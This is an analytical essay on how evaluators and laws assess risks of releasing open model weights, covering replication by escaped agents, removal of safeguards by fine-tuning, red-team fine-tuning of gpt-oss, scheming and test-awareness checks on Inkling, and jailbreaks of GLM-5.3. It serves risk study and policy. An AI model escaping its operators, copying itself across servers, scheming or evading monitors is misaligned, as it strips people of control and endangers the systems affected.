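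The average of the worst 1% also changes the most, rising fiftyfold between the first column and the last, while the mean rises about ninefold and the single worst deployment stays the same. An evaluator who uses this average to take rare deployers seriously therefore relies heavily on the least certain number in the calculation. The Royal Academy of Engineering raised a similar problem in its 2021 review of the British government's risk assessments. It advised against making likelihood the main basis for setting priorities, because likelihood is hard to estimate confidently across all risks, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed.

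The evaluator can partly get around this by working backwards. If a developer will accept at most a 25% yearly chance of at least one incident, this population can include up to 17 reckless deployers. Judging whether there are more than 17 is easier than estimating the exact number, and people who disagree about the estimate may still agree on which side of 17 it falls. If the plausible range runs from 1 to 100, though, the calculation cannot show whether the risk is acceptable, and the developer will have to gather evidence or accept that it is guessing.

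Averages are also open to abuse because widespread careful use makes a model look safer. If another 900,000 careful deployments join the original 100,000, the mean falls to about a seventh of its former level and the average of the worst 1% falls by four-fifths, even though nobody has become more careful and the expected number of incidents has risen by 43%. A developer could lower the average this way by counting every phone that runs a small version of its model. An opponent of release could raise it by leaving out the careful majority or adding reckless deployers without evidence. Evaluators should therefore report the expected total and the size of each group alongside any average.

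### Thresholds that depend on the surroundings

The rate of incidents also depends on what happens around an agent once it goes wrong. Tse and colleagues account for this by judging a model on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where the model runs and under what oversight. The threat source is whatever could set off the harm, including malicious users, human error and misalignment. Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards, and societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the damage. A model crosses the risk threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

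Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they examine, but the idea suits autonomous replication well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an escaped agent makes 0.3 working copies of itself a day, and each copy does the same. If cloud companies take four days to find and close an agent's accounts, each agent leaves 1.2 copies on average, and the number of agents grows by a fifth each generation. If the companies take two days, each leaves 0.6, and one escape leads to an average of 2.5 agents, including the first, before replication stops. Faster account closures could therefore make weights that were too dangerous to publish one year acceptable the next, with no change to the model or the people running it.

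Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider both the distribution of versions that people may make of a model and the upper limit of what anyone could extract from it. Developers need the distribution to estimate how often something will go wrong and the upper limit to judge how bad it could be. Even when they know the upper limit, they still need the distribution, because the risk from maliciously modified versions depends on how likely those versions are and who will run them.

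The verdict puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. A model belongs in the yellow zone if the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers or hosting the model while the evaluation continues. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Most yellow-zone restrictions stop working as soon as the weights are public. A developer can keep a yellow-zone model restricted indefinitely, but needs evidence that the model belongs in the green zone before publishing it fully.

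Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each dimension. This is sensible where the dimensions affect one another, but it makes the verdict hard to check. Two reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake. The reviewers could at least publish the assumption they disagree on, such as whether cloud companies take two days or four.

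It is also unclear whose resilience should count. Tse and colleagues refer to the society that receives the model, but every country receives published weights at once. An agent that one country's cloud companies would shut down in two days may last much longer on servers elsewhere, and from there it can reach machines anywhere. Evaluators who use the least resilient country are again making a worst-case assumption, about places instead of people, while those who use an average may approve a model that can spread from the least resilient countries.

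Developers could abuse this rule by counting defences that don't really exist. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a national SARS plan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan but received none that covered the whole country, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed. Developers have more incentive to overstate defences than those assessors, who had no product to sell. Z.AI, for example, publishes models to which its own framework would apply. A developer that relies on cloud companies to stop stray agents should therefore have to show that those companies can do so, for example by releasing harmless test agents with their permission and measuring how long the agents survive.

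### Release in stages

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can open access gradually beforehand and, at each stage, replace some of its assumptions about deployers with observations. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans while they still control the model. Özcan and colleagues would make each increase in openness depend on credible evidence of safety. A typical sequence starts with outside auditors, moves to vetted partners and then to paying customers of a hosted version, and ends with the release of the weights. Z.AI followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3.

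Small trials reveal common failures much better than rare ones. If 1,000 vetted organisations each use a model for three months without an incident, they accumulate 250 years of use. By a standard rule of thumb, the developer can then be 95% confident that each organisation's yearly chance of an incident is below 3 in 250, or 1.2%. The developer would need about 300,000 years of use without an incident to show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, the rate for careless deployers in the earlier example.

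The trial also samples the wrong deployers, because vetting selects careful organisations. If these 1,000 resemble the careful group in the example, the chance of seeing any incident in three months is about 1 in 40,000. The trial would almost certainly pass without one whether the eventual population included 10 reckless deployers or 1,000. This selection matters less when testing for human misuse, because vetted security experts can imitate an attacker on purpose. Neglect is harder to imitate, because people who know they are in a safety trial tend to pay attention.

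Developers could learn more about autonomy from the stages in two ways. They could include ordinary customers who leave agents running for weeks, while the provider can still stop the agents. They could also count near misses, such as an agent trying to create an account or move files to an outside server without permission. If near misses were a thousand times as common as incidents, 4,000 careless customers would produce about ten near misses in three months, enough to compare one model with another. The provider would still see only the version it hosts. To learn about modified versions, it would have to let some users download the weights, and a single leak would then end the staged release.

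A developer could present an uneventful trial as proof of safety, or stay at the hosted stage because it is profitable and call the delay a precaution. Both are harder if the developer announces before each stage what it will measure, how many near misses would stop it from proceeding, and what result would lead it to publish the weights.

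## What laws and company policies tell evaluators to assume

Laws and company safety policies also have to rest on assumptions about the people who will run a model. Most describe foreseeable use or a human attacker with limited resources, and few specify how closely anyone will watch the model.

### SB 1047 and modified models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition covered autonomous action as well as misuse, since it included harm on that scale from a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if a person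 who did the same would be committing a serious crime.

Developers would also have been responsible for derivatives of their models, including unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned by others, and copies combined with other software. Their tests would have had to address changes such as adding tools or removing safeguards, and they could not have released a model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. However, anyone who fine-tuned a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. The original developer would therefore have had to consider the worst case for fine-tuning only below that threshold, which allowed ten times the computing budget that the AI company Magic gave its imagined hacker. The bill set no such limit on the tools or software that someone might add.

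An earlier draft dealt with modification even more directly. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the draft counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after fine-tuning or other changes. The draft also took marginal risk into account by requiring that the harm be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The final text kept some of this requirement by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere.

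Critics argued that no open release could comply. Brooks (2024), who was head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, wrote in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill "requires the impossible from open-source developers". He objected that developers would have to guarantee a model's safety even after sophisticated attackers had spent $10 million modifying it. He also objected that they would have to trace harmful actions back to their models, which he compared to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Mozilla (2024), in a letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, said the bill called for assurances that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", and was particularly concerned about derivatives. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter published by the House Science Committee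 Democrats, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response.

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, denied that it would effectively ban open releases. In a letter to two investment firms, Wiener (2024) wrote that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. One of the firms, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), replied that the draft applied this duty to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it. The final text limits the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign for the bill said developers could publish any model they had tested and reasonably found to lack the hazardous capabilities.

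This is a good answer for a model that stays harmless after $10 million of fine-tuning. The final bill required reasonable care, so the developer would not have had to guarantee the result. But the critics were largely right about a model that fine-tuning could make dangerous, because its developer could not rely on safeguards that other people can remove. The effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training data may last longer. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities closely tied to useful ones. That is a serious problem for autonomy, because an agent that can rent a server and install software for its owner has most of the skills it needs to copy itself.

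Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024), so no court had to decide how much care was reasonable.

### The NTIA report

Two months before the veto, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported to President Biden on whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) used a definition from his executive order on AI, which covered large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. Models with safeguards were still covered. The word "easily" rules out a deployer with unlimited resources, but the definition gives no figure for the skill, money or time a deployer would need.

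The dangerous abilities in the definition include evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. It is unclear whether the model has to do this on its own initiative or could be helping a person. An evaluator would need to know, because a model that can deceive a supervisor when instructed may never do so unprompted.

NTIA based its policy recommendations on marginal risk. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, track how long open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if necessary. NTIA acknowledged that evidence for a restriction might appear only after a developer had built or released a dangerous model.

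### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act.

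The code's signatories must consider loss of control for every model the safety chapter covers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists it as one of the code's four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without anyone acting maliciously. It includes self-replication among the possible causes.

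The code's assumptions about deployers are closer to a realistic range than to the worst-case default. In it, Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider the software people may combine with a model and the computing power available to run it, "as reasonably foreseeable". For misuse, they expect testers to match the realistic abilities of the attackers in the scenario and the tools and software that people will probably use with the model.

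A foreseeable deployer may be careless. A hobbyist who gives an agent a payment card and leaves it running for six weeks is easy to foresee, and a developer that tested only hospital-style use would overlook such people. It is harder to say whether developers should foresee a well-funded group that trains a model to hide from its operators. The code lets developers decide how many scenarios to use and how detailed to make them, so two companies could test for very different deployers and both claim to comply.

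The code's list of possible sources of risk gives evaluators more reason to consider open release, because it includes how a developer distributes the model, how much human oversight there is, and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. An evaluator of open weights should therefore consider modified versions as well as the original. However, the code sets no budget for the modification and no minimum level of oversight.

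Where data are poor, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and ask developers to extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends. For an open-weight model, this means forecasting how many people will run it and what they will be able to make it do. The code also requires developers to monitor models after release and repeat the assessment when the risks change. If the result is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, but neither step changes copies that people have already downloaded.

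### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on a provider's duties for it if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. SB 1047 had a similar ratio for fine-tuning, with a limit of 30% of the computing power at which the bill began to apply.

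This test identifies companies that do extensive further training, but it misses the changes that matter most for safety. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, someone modifying it would need to use more than 3.3 × 10^25 to pass the threshold. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, as early work on Llama 2-Chat showed. Someone who publishes a version without safeguards, or one trained to persist when its owner tries to stop it, can stay far below the threshold.

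SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over such a version. Under the EU rules, the developer should consider foreseeable tampering before release, but it is unclear who has a provider's duties for the altered copy. Samwald and colleagues encourage developers to cooperate with downstream modifiers and share information about risks. That could work with a company that adapts a model for hospitals, but an anonymous person who uploads a modified version has little reason to cooperate.

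Making the original developer responsible for every modification would bring back the problem that SB 1047's critics described, while treating every modifier as a provider would impose a large developer's duties on students and small firms. A threshold based on what the modification does, such as removing safeguards or training a model to resist shutdown, would address the danger more directly than one based on computing power, although regulators would still have to find the person responsible.

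### NIST guidance and SB 53

Lofgren objected that SB 1047 relied on standards that did not yet exist. Wiener (2024) replied by citing draft guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published that July. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, with more on open models and marginal risk. Both drafts are about deliberate misuse, so they can help an evaluator decide which attackers to test for, but are little help in estimating how long a careless owner might leave an agent running unsupervised.

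Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). It requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risk. Zhang notes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency instead of prescribing technical measures. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and its requirement to test derivatives. Large developers choose and publish their own thresholds and tests, so they also choose which deployers to assume.

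The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers autonomous action by a model, including evading the control of its developer or user, and committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. In either case, the incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The reference to the user matters for open weights because a developer has no control over a downloaded copy, so the model has no developer control to evade. An agent that escapes the control of a careless hobbyist fits the definition, but one that its owner deliberately releases fits less well, since it may be doing what the owner wanted. The wording on crimes without oversight would cover some deliberate releases, but it might not cover an agent that only spread across other people's machines.

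### Company frameworks

The law leaves many of these choices to developers, so their policies matter a great deal. Zhang examined the frontier safety policies of twelve companies as they stood in April 2026 and recorded how each company described the people who might misuse its models. The table compares four companies that have published open-weight models.

| Company and date of framework | Human attackers it describes | How testers should allow for them |
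|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic technical training, experts, professional hackers | Approximate the high end of what attackers are expected to achieve, given their access |
| Meta, April 2026 | Low-, moderate- and high-skill actors, including well-resourced groups | Model competent attackers suited to the deployment, with their costs and access to computing power and laboratories |
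| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Low- to medium-resourced actors for weapons, well-resourced states for hacking | Add the kind of software that people are likely to build around the model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | People with a science education, PhD-level experts, hackers of low to high skill | Extrapolate to the resources available to the attackers |

OpenAI's framework is the clearest about modification. Under it, testers should match their methods to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning models whose weights OpenAI will release. OpenAI followed this approach with gpt-oss. Meta's framework ties the abilities of its "competent, incentivized adversaries" to the particular deployment, so they are not necessarily a worst case. Meta can describe that deployment in detail for a hosted model, but has to guess at it if it publishes the weights.

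These standards are realistic only if the company says what its labels mean. As Zhang complains, many of the policies don't define terms such as "expert" or "well-resourced". One test team could spend $10,000 imitating a well-resourced actor, another could spend $1 million, and both could claim to have followed the policy.

Many large open-weight developers have published even less. Zhang finds that DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed which attackers they consider, although anyone can modify and run their models. Z.AI is more explicit, at least on paper, since its framework with Concordia AI assumes a well-resourced actor.

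All the descriptions in the table concern misuse. OpenAI's April 2025 framework named autonomous replication as a subject for further research but set no threshold for it. Google DeepMind goes further in its framework by asking whether a model has enough awareness of its situation and enough ability to avoid basic oversight to undermine human control if nobody adds further protection. This comes close to assuming a deployer who doesn't monitor the model. But the framework suggests an automated monitor of the model's reasoning as one protection, and people who download a model can run it without one.

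### Where the rules leave supervision unstated

None of these laws or policies fully adopts the worst-case default. SB 1047 came closest in its treatment of modified models, but it limited the fine-tuning for which the original developer was responsible. The EU code relies on foreseeable use, and most company policies describe a human attacker with limited resources. Rules that cover modification usually address what a person could do with the altered model rather than what the model might do unprompted.

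The laws describe the harm from autonomy more specifically than the conditions that lead to it. SB 1047 and SB 53 both include a lack of human oversight as part of the incident they are meant to prevent. Neither specifies how long evaluators should leave an agent alone during a test, how much money they should give it, or whether anyone should be able to stop it. Two developers could test the same agent, one checking it every hour and the other leaving it alone for six weeks, and both could report that they had tested for loss of control.

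## How worst-case tests and warnings have fared in actual releases

Developers who publish weights must decide for themselves what these rules leave open. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make their models, then published the models. Their decisions are relevant to the criticism that no model can pass a worst-case test. The opposite criticism, that people who assume the worst raise false alarms, became pressing in 2026. Anthropic held back a model in April because of its hacking abilities, and by about the end of August anyone could download a model that came close to it.

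### OpenAI's adversary

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good facilities for training models, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could train gpt-oss much further but could not have built an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers acted as this adversary, using the company's most effective training methods. They looked only for ways people could misuse the model.

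The researchers produced one version that refused almost no dangerous requests, and others that were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, one of OpenAI's leading hosted models at the time, and in biology also with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse, so that they compared ability rather than willingness.

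| Tests | Altered gpt-oss and o3 | Altered gpt-oss and other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on three | gpt-oss usually the most capable |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking problems | Behind | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

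Further training raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The published model scored 0 on one set of long written questions because it would not answer them. The altered version did better than human experts on that set, but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The gain on professional-level problems was within the margin of error, and OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

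OpenAI judged these results against the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High in both fields, and the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on average. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

### Why gpt-oss passed

Because gpt-oss passed, worst-case assumptions do not rule out every open release. But a test that every model passes is useless, so it also matters that gpt-oss probably could have failed. In July 2025 OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as having reached the High level in biology. If the altered gpt-oss had performed as well as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI would have had strong grounds for withholding the weights.

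The test was informative partly because it assumed an adversary with limited money and skill. Someone with unlimited amounts of both could have trained a more dangerous model without gpt-oss, so testing against such an adversary would have shown nothing about the release.

The high threshold mattered at least as much. With extra training, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, so it would have failed a rule against any advance on models people could already download. OpenAI allowed a small advance as long as the model stayed below the High capability level.

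Comparison with other models made that advance look small. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as published. An evaluator who saw only how much training had raised the scores might have concluded that publishing the weights would greatly expand what an amateur could do.

OpenAI lacked the capacity to give the rival models the same extra training, so it compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered competitors. This made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. For a decision about gpt-oss, that errs on the side of caution, but nobody learned how dangerous an adversary could make DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, which people could already download. For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study is little help in judging what gpt-oss added to the hacking abilities of open-weight models.

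OpenAI also warned against relying on comparisons alone, because small advances can add up over a series of releases. It expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's framework tracks a third category, self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to advance AI research. It is the category closest to autonomy, and OpenAI did not train gpt-oss for it. The researchers judged the model far from the High level in this category and thought modest extra training was unlikely to change that.

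The hacking results give this judgment some support. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model lost time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, and guessed or dropped promising approaches too early. An agent with these problems would struggle to keep itself running on rented servers for weeks. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training was unlikely to fix them.

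However, a model's distance from the self-improvement threshold is poor evidence about whether it can replicate. Renting a server and copying files to it takes much less ability than advancing AI research, so a model far from the threshold could still copy itself. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had used simple agent software, and that other researchers had obtained better results by dividing the work among several agents. All of the tests measured what the model could do when told to, and none involved leaving it alone with money and an internet connection.

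The method would transfer to autonomy fairly easily. An evaluator could assume the same adversary, who has a budget in the millions of dollars but cannot build a model from scratch, and have a team train the model to run for long periods without help. The evaluator might set the threshold at keeping a working copy running for a month on a starting budget of $1,000, and would compare the results with those of the best agents people can already run from downloaded weights. The evaluator would also have to test the unaltered model with no instructions to replicate, since testing a malicious adversary's version would not show what a careless owner's agent would do.

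### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method before it ran the final experiments. They included METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

The adopted changes improved the study. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overstated models' performance and added training data closer to what the test measured. It adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for new tests. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

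METR was least satisfied with the threshold for the High level. It asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides by weighing test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the High threshold, which largely determined the result.

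The review was not fully independent either. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR also identified a deployer that OpenAI's assumptions excluded, a biotechnology start-up with more money than the imagined adversary. Without intending any harm, the start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publish the new weights for others to build on. A similar omission could matter for autonomy. A software company might spend heavily to train an open-weight model to look after customers' servers for months without supervision. If it then published the weights, a hobbyist could download an agent far better at keeping itself running without human help than anything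 the original developer had tested.

### Inkling and a rising baseline

Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 assessment of its Inkling models was broader. The company itself tested for dangerous knowledge, responses to harmful requests and misbehaviour by agents, and studied how dangerous the models could become with further training. It also gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested, all of which are associated with loss of control. Test awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

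Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and released the weights. Inkling is a second model that passed after its developer looked for the worst version of it. The outside testing also shows that a developer can consider loss of control in a release decision and still release the model. But testing the original model for scheming cannot rule out scheming in versions that other people train later.

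Thinking Machines Lab described Inkling as less capable than the leading models, so it mainly compared Inkling with models people could already download. That comparison had become much less demanding since the release of gpt-oss. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. By June 2026, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading hosted model from that February. A developer could therefore have published a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss in the summer of 2026 and still truthfully said that it added little, which is the gradual rise OpenAI had warned about.

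Thinking Machines Lab recognised part of the problem when it wrote that not advancing the most dangerous abilities was "important but not sufficient" for release. It also asked whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. A model that is no more capable than its rivals might still be cheaper to run, easier to customise, or able to work with images and sound. For autonomy risks, ease of use could matter more than peak ability, because it affects how many people leave agents running.

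### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, describe it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme, and they found more than 10,000 exploitable flaws in critical software.

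Others described the danger more strongly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicted chaos. Lambert later quoted both remarks, along with Anthropic's own statement that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe. None of the passages he quotes gives a date or an amount of damage, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

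In the spring, Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models on a benchmark of 41 known flaws described by Anthropic. It achieved complete attacks on 21, while the only other model to achieve any managed two and needed special software to do it. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had found GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already launched, about level with Mythos Preview on a range of other hacking tests. In June Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5. These launches are weak evidence about open weights, however, because both companies could monitor their customers and refuse requests.

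### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, Z.AI limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reported. It also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities the model had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux.

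A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, because it later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, but the delay was a change in practice. Tse and colleagues published that framework, which sets stricter capability triggers for open weights, more than two months after Z.AI released GLM-5.3.

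Two weeks was enough time to warn the maintainers of some affected software, but probably not to fix 2,436 flaws and install the fixes on everyone's machines. Z.AI had described systems that screened requests and monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training carries over to downloaded copies. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, the simple techniques that usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

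Judging hosted models by Claude makes them look safer than they generally are. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both companies can still repair their safeguards.

How close GLM-5.3 came to the Claude Mythos models depends on the test. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article about Anthropic's September analysis, gives the number of working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) each model built in 410 attempts. The other figures in the table are Z.AI's own, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

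| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Exploitation tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

The first row amounts to success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. With 410 independent attempts by each model, the usual margin of error for the gap is about 4.6 percentage points, so the two are indistinguishable on this test. The margin would be wider if the attempts were repeated tries at a smaller number of flaws. The last two rows show GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, although it was just as good at finding them.

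Both companies had an interest in the results. Anthropic sells a competing product, and its caution in April looks justified if GLM-5.3 is dangerous. Z.AI gains customers if its model seems close to the best. Z.AI had placed the previous version, GLM-5.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that the model could not have seen in training. In its September assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues cite, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. There is therefore outside evidence that the model is strong, though its exact distance from Mythos still rests on the two companies' word.

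Anthropic was right that such abilities would spread quickly. Less than five months passed between its announcement and the release of weights that matched Mythos Preview on at least one test. This does not show whether the result would be a disaster.

### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been fine

On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.AI had published the weights, Lambert argued that the alarm had been mistaken. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. In his view, opponents of open weights had in effect predicted that current models would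 cripple the internet's infrastructure, and they were about to be proved wrong.

In this argument, a release in August serves as a substitute for one in April. In between, the organisations in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws, and software makers everywhere had been warned about what was coming. Criminals who downloaded GLM-5.3 therefore faced better defences than they would have in the spring. Some of the calm Lambert observed may have resulted from the caution he was criticising, but nobody can measure how much.

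Open-weight models also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Another expert quoted by The Next Web calls that overstated. Delangue has a stake in the debate because his company depends on open models, but withholding the weights would still have deprived it of a tool it used to defend itself.

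Later in October, so many serious vulnerabilities became public that people began to call the month "Black October". They included flaws in GitLab, a service for developing software, and in the programming language PHP. In his second post, on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his argument but regretted not defining "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse.

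October's events are also inconclusive. Lambert mostly describes the discovery of flaws, which allows them to be repaired. Defenders had already used Mythos Preview, a hosted model, to find thousands of flaws, so many of those discovered in October might have been found without GLM-5.3. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that hackers have been stealing from such exchanges for years.

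The best evidence about GLM-5.3 is Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox fixes that users had not yet received. The model produced a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in an affected version of the browser. Lambert accepts that this could have serious consequences, but notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can do a difficult part of an attack cheaply, but people have to carry out the remaining steps, so weeks can pass before that ability leads to visible harm.

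### What a quiet month can prove

If an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1-p)^n. This falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to -3. So someone who observes no events in n trials can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

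The rule also applies to periods of time. Blanco reported that by 6 October, about 40 days after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Forty days without an attack is consistent with a true rate as high as 3 in 40 days, or about 27 a year. The next table gives the chance of seeing no attacks, assuming attacks occur independently and at a steady average rate.

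| True rate of serious attacks | Chance of none in 40 days | Chance of none in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0.3% | Below 0.001% |
| One a month | 27% | Below 0.001% |
| One a year | 90% | 37% |
| One a decade | 99% | 90% |

Lambert's evidence therefore counts strongly against predictions of a serious attack every week. It hardly affects the claim that open weights might cause one catastrophe in ten years, because 40 days without a catastrophe would be 99% likely even if that claim were true. Showing with 95% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once a decade would take 30 years without one, which is longer than anyone would use GLM-5.3.

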